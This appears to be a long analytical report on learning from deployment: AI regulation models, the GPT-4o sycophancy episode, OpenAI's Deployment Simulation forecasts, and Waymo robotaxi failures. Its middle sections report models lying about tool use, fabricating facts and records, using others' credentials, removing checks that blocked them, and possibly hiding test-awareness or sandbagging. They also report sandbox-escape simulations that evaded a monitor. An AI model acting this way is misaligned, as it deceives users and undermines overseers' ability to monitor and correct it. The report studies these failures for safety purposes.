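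Years without a disaster are also weak evidence of safety if the danger hasn't had a chance to appear. Acemoglu and Lensman's equation lowers the probability of disaster with each such year at the same underlying rate. But if a disaster becomes possible only after AI reaches some level of ability, the years before then should barely lower the estimate. A developer could therefore become steadily more confident while learning almost nothing about its next system.

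*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies this kind of false confidence. Its regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how fast, or whether it can learn anything. In the worst case, the developer continues because no disaster has happened, although the regulator, with the same information, would want it to stop. A tax that rises steadily with development can't reliably prevent this, and society's losses have no upper limit.

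Koh and Sanguanmoo propose letting the developer work freely up to a fixed quota, then making it stop. Until then, the developer can respond to anything it discovers, including by stopping early. The regulator can raise the quota as it becomes more confident, but only based on what it has learned itself. For a chatbot, this might mean a limit of 10,000 users that rises after an independent audit, but not after the company merely reports that nothing has gone wrong.

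### Who has the information, and who goes first

Regulators often have to ask companies about a product's dangers. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) finds that competition can make the answers less useful. An established company already earns money without the innovation, so it recommends approval only if its own version would be an improvement. New companies have no existing earnings to lose, so they recommend approval whenever they expect to win the market, whether or not the product is good for society. The regulator therefore learns more from the established company. But if ten equally capable companies compete, that company has only a 10% chance of having the best product, and it won't recommend an innovation that would benefit a rival.

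A cautious regulator may then reject good products. Callander and Li's example is FM radio in the 1930s, when the established broadcaster RCA warned American regulators that FM would interfere with AM radio and television. The resulting restrictions delayed FM's widespread use by more than a decade. With enough competitors, the regulator in the model switches to approving by default, which also lets more harmful products through.

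This complicates the argument of Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour competition among developers because it makes society more resilient. But Callander and Li's model covers innovations that are hard to reverse, and it assumes that companies can offer only unverifiable advice. It doesn't apply where small experiments are possible or where companies can show verifiable evidence. Requiring test results that outsiders can check would therefore avoid much of the problem without limiting competition.

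Gans's model has a single planner, so it also leaves out a conflict between countries. In the worked example, a country that adopts AI fully gains 0.13. Another country that waits and watches gains 0.63, because it gets the information without the first period's loss. Every government would prefer another to go first, so together they may experiment too little, a problem Gans acknowledges. Companies have the opposite incentive. A company that receives the whole benefit but bears only a fifth of the damage expects to gain 0.7 in the first period, so it would adopt immediately. Governments could therefore be too cautious about a product while companies are too hasty about the same one.

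### Keeping another design available

Finding a harm is much more useful when people have something safer to switch to. In his paper on adoption, Gans therefore recommends public funding for a variety of AI designs, including ones that few people use. Companies and scientists tend to concentrate on the leading design, and by the time its harms are clear, the alternatives may be too far behind to replace it.

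Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, gives the example of nuclear power. Heavy-water reactors were at first cheaper to run than light-water reactors and probably safer. But light-water reactors went into nuclear submarines, and private companies then developed them for power stations. By the time the Three Mile Island accident raised safety concerns in the 1970s, the other designs had fallen behind.

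That second paper also qualifies the case for variety. Suppose each round of research adds 10 to a design's benefit, but the design turns out to cause harm of 15. After one round it is worth −5 and people should abandon it, but after a second successful round it would be worth +5. Society can therefore respond to the harm by improving the harmful design, which Gans calls doubling down, as well as by developing an alternative. With these numbers, an alternative that hasn't been developed yet should get more of the research money if its own chance of being harmful is below one third, and the known design should get more if it isn't. This assumes that the harm stays fixed while the benefit grows. If harm grew in proportion to capability, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, a second round would raise it to 30 and leave the design worth −10.

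Supporters of permissive deployment usually have in mind a variety of settings, which is different from a variety of designs. A hundred apps built on one model give people a hundred places to discover a fault. But if the fault is in the model itself, switching apps won't help, and customers need a different model that is already good enough to do the work.

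## What real use of chatbots reveals that earlier tests miss

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update had passed every formal test, but in use the model was sycophantic. It agreed with users too readily, even when that meant confirming their doubts, feeding their anger or encouraging impulsive acts. Such behaviour can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

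### How the GPT-4o update passed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks. The company ran fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Its safety tests mostly checked whether a malicious user could get harmful help, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model. Finally, the company ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of users who had the old one.

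None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had not yet made their work part of the release process.

The A/B test involved real use, so it could have exposed the model's sycophancy. But it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage, on which a flattering model does well. OpenAI had also added users' ratings to the signals that trained the update. It thinks these ratings favoured agreeable replies and helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check, so the training and the trial probably shared a bias. A trial with ten times as many users would have measured their approval more precisely, but the model would still have passed.

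Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good scores, and it released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

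Supporters of permissive deployment can fairly cite this episode. Wide use took about three days to expose a fault that a series of tests had missed, and OpenAI could undo the release. The company also learned that far more users were asking for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, so a fault in the model's manner had become a safety problem.

But OpenAI also had a warning before release. A handful of people who talked to the model said it felt slightly off, and OpenAI later called its decision to launch wrong. The testers hadn't pinpointed the fault, and a company that held back every update that felt slightly off would hold back many good ones. OpenAI could still have asked the testers what felt off and written a test for it, which might have taken a few days and exposed no users to the fault.

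Afterwards OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the measurements looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and list known limitations with each update. It also planned to run early trials in some cases with users who volunteer to give detailed feedback. These would be small supervised experiments, and volunteers who describe what bothers them might catch faults that don't show up in ratings.

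### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Somebody at OpenAI had to think of testing for sycophancy before a test could catch it. A later method, Deployment Simulation, reduces this problem by reusing conversations that people have already had. Williams, Carroll and colleagues, who developed it at OpenAI, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
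2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Have another AI model, with fixed instructions, count each known kind of misbehaviour. Its share of the replies is the forecast.
5. After release, count the same things in real conversations and compare.

If 20 of 100,000 regenerated replies describe a web search that never happened, for instance, the forecast for that fault is 20 per 100,000.

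The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business customers, other companies' software built on OpenAI's models, and the coding agent Codex, so the main results describe ordinary chat. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forms of forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the other nine involved deception.

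Just knowing whether a problem will become more or less common would help a developer decide whether to release a model. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual hard prompts, which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. Across three launches, the rates of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses involved extremist content, where no model failed the test at any launch, so the test could not detect a change. With smaller changes included, the gap narrows to 20 correct out of 27 for the simulation and 16 for the hard prompts.

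The hard prompts also came from real conversations, so realism alone doesn't explain the difference. The simulation's main advantage was that it used a representative sample of what people ask, including requests that had never caused trouble.

Forecasting the rates themselves proved harder. Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The high correlation doesn't show that the forecasts were close to the actual rates, because a method that always guessed half the true rate would score 1.0. The rates also ranged from under one to several hundred per 100,000 replies, so any method that can tell common faults from rare ones would score well.

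A more revealing baseline is the assumption that rates will not change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories and had no advantage overall. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in eight of those, but a developer learns which categories changed that much only after release.

Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how uneven the results were. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

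| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but it underestimated calculator hacking 21-fold. In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. This fault had first appeared earlier, with GPT-5.1, and was the only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in the whole period. A retrospective audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 release found it, so the method could have discovered the fault before the public encountered it.

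Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Williams and colleagues estimate that their worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had copied the real environment perfectly. They have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause.

The simulation's failure on emotional reliance, one of the faults closest to sycophancy, may be harder to fix. The simulation replaces one reply in a conversation whose earlier replies came from an older model. Preliminary experiments that replaced several replies gave no clear improvement. But people may come to rely on a chatbot over weeks, and an old conversation can't show how its user would have responded to the new model.

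The researchers made their first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release in March 2026 and revised them in April, before looking at the results. The first set did not beat the hard prompts by a statistically significant margin. The revised set did, but the researchers then found mistakes in their comparison. After they corrected these mistakes, the result was borderline (p = 0.047), and they do not treat it as confirmed. The evidence for the method therefore comes from a modest number of comparisons at one company, most of which support it.

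### Agents and public data

Simulating an agent is harder because its next step depends on the result of its last action. It might read a file, change it and run a program, and an old conversation doesn't show what would have happened if a new model had acted differently. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second AI model simulate the tools. They gave it the results from the original session, a copy of the code as it then stood, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's own staff. An AI judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. Without the extra materials, the judge mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6% of the time. With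 all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI learned that it misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories in these simulations.

Only OpenAI has its users' conversations, so outsiders need another source, such as the WildChat collection that Sheahan and Carroll tested. Forecasts based on WildChat for three models were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, somewhat better than guessing. When tested on WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at close to the real rate, although people had written these conversations long before that model existed.

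WildChat was a much poorer guide to agents' faults, perhaps because its conversations were short. About two-thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the AI judge made the forecasts only slightly worse on average, but it roughly tripled errors for concealed uncertainty, probably because a judge that can't see a model's doubts has trouble telling that the model hid them.

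### How much use the tests need

Deployment Simulation used 1.3 million conversations, which a chatbot with ten million conversations a day produces in about three hours. WildChat collected about a million in just over a year from people who received free access and agreed to publication, and those conversations were still useful two or three years later. This is good evidence in favor of some deployment with records kept, but it gives little reason to think that another hundred million conversations of the same kind would improve the tests much.

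Misbehaviour rates for a single model typically varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. OpenAI was adjusting the system during those weeks, which could explain some of the variation. Williams and colleagues think newer conversations would have improved their forecasts. Whatever the cause of the variation, developers seem to need regular samples more than very large ones.

Defenders of wide deployment could reply that a small pilot attracts unusual users, whose conversations predict everyone else's badly. The gap between WildChat and OpenAI's private data gives a rough estimate of this prediction error for chat, although WildChat's age must account for part of it. The error is much larger for agents, and somebody has to use them before there are any records to study. This is a good argument for letting people use a new kind of product early. It doesn't require millions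 of users, since OpenAI's agent study drew only on its own employees. But employees of an AI company mostly write software, so their sessions would be a poor guide to how an agent handles a pensioner's bank account.

### When a model recognises the test

Real conversations also make better tests because they contain fewer signs of evaluation. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as real use or a test. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of the records in each group of standard tests. The standard tests had obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mislabelled seemed to be mostly ones in which users were trying out the chatbot or wanted help with schoolwork.

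A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise reason about whether it is being tested. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of an alignment test (a check on whether the model behaves as its developers intend) in only 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% and 26.8% of the time in two groups of actual alignment tests.

Models can pick up this habit from training that has nothing to do with safety tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) followed the o3 model through a stage of training that was meant to improve its abilities and included no alignment training. The share of alignment tests in which o3 voiced such suspicions rose from 2% to 20.6%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that thinking about how graders work broadly helps models get high scores, so further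 training of this kind may encourage more of it.

Later training can make a model's habit of reasoning about graders or overseers harder to see. In one test that gave a model a strong incentive to falsify records, such reasoning fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% between the end of the ability training and o3's release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or to leave such thoughts out of its written reasoning.

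Newer models show far more of this awareness. In one pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, 凤凰网 reports. Anthropic found awareness of testing in 43% of its own audit transcripts for the model, up from 32–36% for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The 96% and 43% figures aren't comparable, because Anthropic counted only cases where readings of the model's internal activity linked the awareness to something it chose to do. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a similar finding from OpenAI, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

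In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how well six models respected warnings they met during a task, both in a test and in comparable situations in real Codex sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a model will behave well only while someone is testing it.

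The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. Models passed 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. In a follow-up experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose raised their scores substantially and naming the wrong one lowered them.

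The real situations matched the test only approximately, and six models is a small sample, but the result shows that evaluation awareness can make a model look more dangerous than it is. A developer who lowered every safety score, assuming that models behave better when tested, would have made these scores less accurate. Hsu and Arnesen could tell the direction of the error only because OpenAI had records of real use.

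The opposite error, in which tests understate a model's dangerous abilities, would be more dangerous. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic says a model could deliberately do badly on tests of these abilities, possibly to improve its chances of release, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic now bases some of its test scenarios on real internal transcripts to make them more convincing. But Infobae reports that OpenAI has found that a setting that seems real to one generation of models can look artificial to the next, and that even a replayed conversation can be recognizable as a test if the simulated tools return inconsistent results.

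Monitoring real use can also miss misbehaviour, because a model may hide it from the monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report for AISI, finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected. In one simulation, researchers told models to escape from a sealed-off computing environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. With the weakest safeguards, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its usual protections, and it refused in 64% of runs, so the figure doesn't predict how often customers will see an escape. But it suggests that developers may miss more of what goes wrong in real use as models improve, unless monitoring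 improves too.

### Failures too rare to sample

Deployment Simulation can measure only behaviour that happens often enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Suppose a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations. The chance that it appears in a simulation of one million conversations is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. A chatbot with ten million conversations a day would still average one such failure a day.

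In *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic tried to predict failures like this before they happen. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, so testers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer even if the model never gives it during the test. They do this for many requests and record the highest probability. This maximum rises in a regular way as the number of requests grows, and the researchers used that pattern to predict behaviour over up to 1,000 times more requests than they had tested.

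Let p be the probability that the most dangerous of n requests produces a given harmful answer. Researchers have found that −ln p falls roughly as a power of n. Suppose p is one in a million for the first 100 requests and one in 10,000 for the first 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, p will be about 6.5% for a million requests. A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 requests once would very probably not have seen the harmful answer.

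The forecast depends on later requests resembling the tested ones. An attacker who keeps rewording a request until it works would break that assumption. Testers must also decide in advance which harmful behaviour to look for, so a company that wasn't thinking about sycophancy would not have found it with this method.

Another approach is to sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling. Williams and colleagues suggest adding this to Deployment Simulation and cite related work, including *Estimating tail risks in language model output distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns poisons, and the model gives dangerous help in one in 1,000 of those and nowhere else. The overall failure rate is one in a million, so a random sample of 100,000 conversations will probably contain no failures. A sample of 100,000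 conversations about poisons will contain about 100. Multiplying that 0.1% failure rate by the topic's 0.1% share of all conversations gives the overall rate of one in a million.

The correction requires knowing how common the topic is in real use, so it depends on records of past deployment. This is another way a moderate amount of use can improve later tests. The correction works only for dangers that testers can connect to a recognisable kind of conversation.

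Developers also search for grave failures directly. Anthropic's Petri tool writes artificial conversations meant to draw out behaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. Sheahan and Carroll compared published Petri scores with their own ranking, in which an OpenAI model judged other models' replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This might mean that models that make fewer everyday mistakes are also less prone to serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll more cautiously suggest that everyday mistakes may also drive much of Petri's overall score, in which case the agreement reveals little about rare catastrophes.

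OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing alongside fixed tests and monitoring. Infobae reports that OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to look for failures, and that they have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user. These audits can reveal possible failures before any customer encounters them, but not how often those failures would happen in use, and agents that find nothing may have looked in the wrong places.

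Past conversations are least useful for finding dangers that come with new abilities. If no earlier model could carry out a complicated cyberattack, users' past requests contain little that would prompt a new model to attempt one, so replaying more of them wouldn't help. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that sampling risky conversations more heavily wouldn't solve this either, and they recommend separate tests for these risks.

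## What robotaxis in many cities have taught

Robotaxis, which are taxis with no human driver, offer the best-documented test of whether new settings reveal new faults. Crash reports, recall filings and school-bus cameras record their failures. They fail on public streets, where anyone can film them, while chatbots mostly fail in private conversations that only the developer can count. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and carries passengers in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas.

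### How many miles prove a car safe

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12 and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people would take billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove safety before release.

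A year later, Kalra and David Groves argued in RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017) against waiting for nearly perfect cars. They compared releasing driverless cars that were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until the cars were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in most of their scenarios, sometimes hundreds of thousands over several decades, because safer cars replaced human drivers sooner.

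This argument is strong if the developer knows its cars are 10% safer. But by the 2016 study's reasoning, confirming a 10% lower death rate would take tens of billions of miles. So developers and regulators have to judge by injuries, which are far more common, and hope that deaths follow the same pattern.

### Waymo's record

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also claims 95% fewer serious crashes.

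Waymo produced this comparison itself, but outsiders can check part of it because the company must report its crashes to the federal government. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) cites independent analyses of earlier data that supported Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. Choosing a human benchmark requires judgement, since people don't report every minor crash to the police. Waymo also suspends service in bad storms while people keep driving, which may make its figures look slightly better.

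An 82% gap is unlikely to come entirely from such choices. The gap is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on the roads they use, but much weaker evidence about deaths. Even with no deaths, 270 million miles would show only that the death rate was probably below 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the human rate in RAND's calculation.

Crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, although the rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The city still ends up with fewer crashes overall if robotaxi rides replace trips with human drivers who are more likely to crash, so the increase, which critics of wide deployment could see as harm growing with use, doesn't by itself show that the city became less safe. Few AI products replace anything as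 dangerous as human driving, so the case for early release is unusually strong here, though it is weaker when the passenger would otherwise have taken a bus.

Waymo's cars could be much safer than people overall and still handle some situations badly.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation the next month in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

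The Atlanta case led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check its own bus-camera footage. Its drivers had reported nothing, but the footage showed Waymo cars illegally passing buses 20 times since term began in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, as School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* explains, and they mostly caught human drivers. Without the cameras, people outside Waymo would probably have missed nearly all of the Waymo violations.

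Waymo had also noticed a problem, which it describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The software already tried to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on.

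Waymo's monitoring found the first known case of the fault on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. The company installed a fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November, finishing within eight weeks of that first case. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault.

However, the cars kept passing buses. In early December the Austin district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses for four hours of tests, but two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025.

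Waymo changed how its software ranked priorities, but this seems to have fixed only one of several causes. Atlanta's schools had recorded violations since May 2025, before the August software release that Waymo blamed, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). A later case in Austin resulted from a remote worker's mistake, which the software change could not prevent. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, describes the case in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

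Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning. People illegally pass Austin's school buses about 7,000 times a year, but they drive far more miles there than Waymo does, so the totals don't show whether people or Waymo's cars do it more often per mile.

The number of incidents after the fix may also make it look less effective than it was, because by then school districts and regulators were looking for violations and Waymo's fleet was growing. Waymo says it has received no citations for school bus violations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, so later improvements may have worked, although schools were closed for part of that time.

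### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the streets. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. Sometimes, though, a car sends a remote worker a request for confirmation before it proceeds. During the blackout so many requests arrived at once that the workers fell behind, and the waiting cars blocked traffic.

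Waymo suspended service that evening and resumed it the next day. It also announced an update that would give the cars information about power cuts, so they could cross intersections with less hesitation. Only another large blackout would show how well this works.

A 20-car pilot would probably have missed this fault, because so few cars could hardly have overwhelmed the remote staff. The blackout is therefore one of the better examples of a failure that appears only at scale. But Waymo could have found the fault without involving the public if someone had thought to simulate a citywide surge of requests.

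The blackout was a correlated failure, in which one fault affects many deployments at once because they share a component. Human drivers make mistakes too, but large numbers of them seldom make the same one at the same time. Another correlated failure probably happened in a Chinese city in April 2026, when at least 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

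### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected the water and slowed the car but did not stop it. The flood swept the car into a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It then recalled 3,791 cars. The road restriction was an interim measure, and Waymo was still developing the permanent fix when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

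The interim measure failed a month later in Atlanta. A storm on 20 May flooded streets before the National Weather Service issued a warning and before Waymo's other safeguards took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. A newspaper videographer riding as a passenger got stuck in water three times on a single trip. Waymo paused service in six southern cities. In November, several of its cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

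Keeping cars away from likely floods works only if someone can predict them. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict. The April recall concerned faster roads, so the later cases may involve a somewhat different fault. Even so, what Waymo learned in San Antonio clearly did not prepare its fleet for water everywhere else.

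### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said freeways had different edge cases (rare and awkward situations). Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that one of the company's engineering directors gave construction and police activity as examples. Both caused trouble within a year. Public use revealed that Waymo had not prepared well enough for hazards it already knew about.

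In April 2026 Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the cases the day after the last one and limited freeway driving until the company had improved its handling of closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and updated all 3,871 affected cars between 16 and 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

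This fix reached the whole fleet in six weeks and seems to have lasted about three months. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight more cars entered closed lanes. Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, but another three entered closed lanes on 9 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. There were no collisions or injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing their repeated entry into construction zones despite the earlier fixes. A widely shared video had also shown a Waymo car trying to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Waymo filed another recall over closed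 lanes on 19 November but was still working on the remedy (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

A second recall filed that day concerned a collision in May. A car had stopped for a police officer directing traffic, but when passing vehicles blocked its view of the officer, it drove on and hit another vehicle. Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November, about six months after the crash.

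Some earlier fixes satisfied the regulator. NHTSA closed a 14-month investigation into 22 reports of collisions and odd behaviour after Waymo issued two recalls, one of them over a collision with a utility pole, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). The lesson about utility poles may have been easier to apply everywhere because poles look much alike, whereas every construction site has its own arrangement of cones, signs and vehicles.

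Central control of its cars usually let Waymo restrict the fleet within a day or so of recognising a danger. It was less reliable for fixing the problem, since lasting repairs took much longer.

### What companies must report

Since 2021 an NHTSA rule called the Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Under the terms adopted in 2025, a company has five days to report a serious crash, such as one that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. For fully driverless cars, it must also report lesser crashes monthly if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000. The earlier terms set a one-day deadline for the most serious crashes.

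The order worked quickly in January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation five days later, and its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) cites the company's crash report as the prompt. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to the company's model. NHTSA is also asking whether the car should have been driving differently so close to a school at drop-off time, which Waymo's braking comparison doesn't address.

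Crash reports would not have revealed the school-bus problem, because the cars hit nobody. The order covers accidents but nearly no near misses. Journalists have filled some of the gap. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* reports that CNN found hundreds of cases in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, including running red lights and driving into oncoming traffic. Waymo called these largely isolated incidents, which is hard for outsiders to check without a count of near misses per mile.

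Reports are also useful only if companies complete them honestly. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, knocking her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and the DMV said the company had not initially shown it that part of the video.

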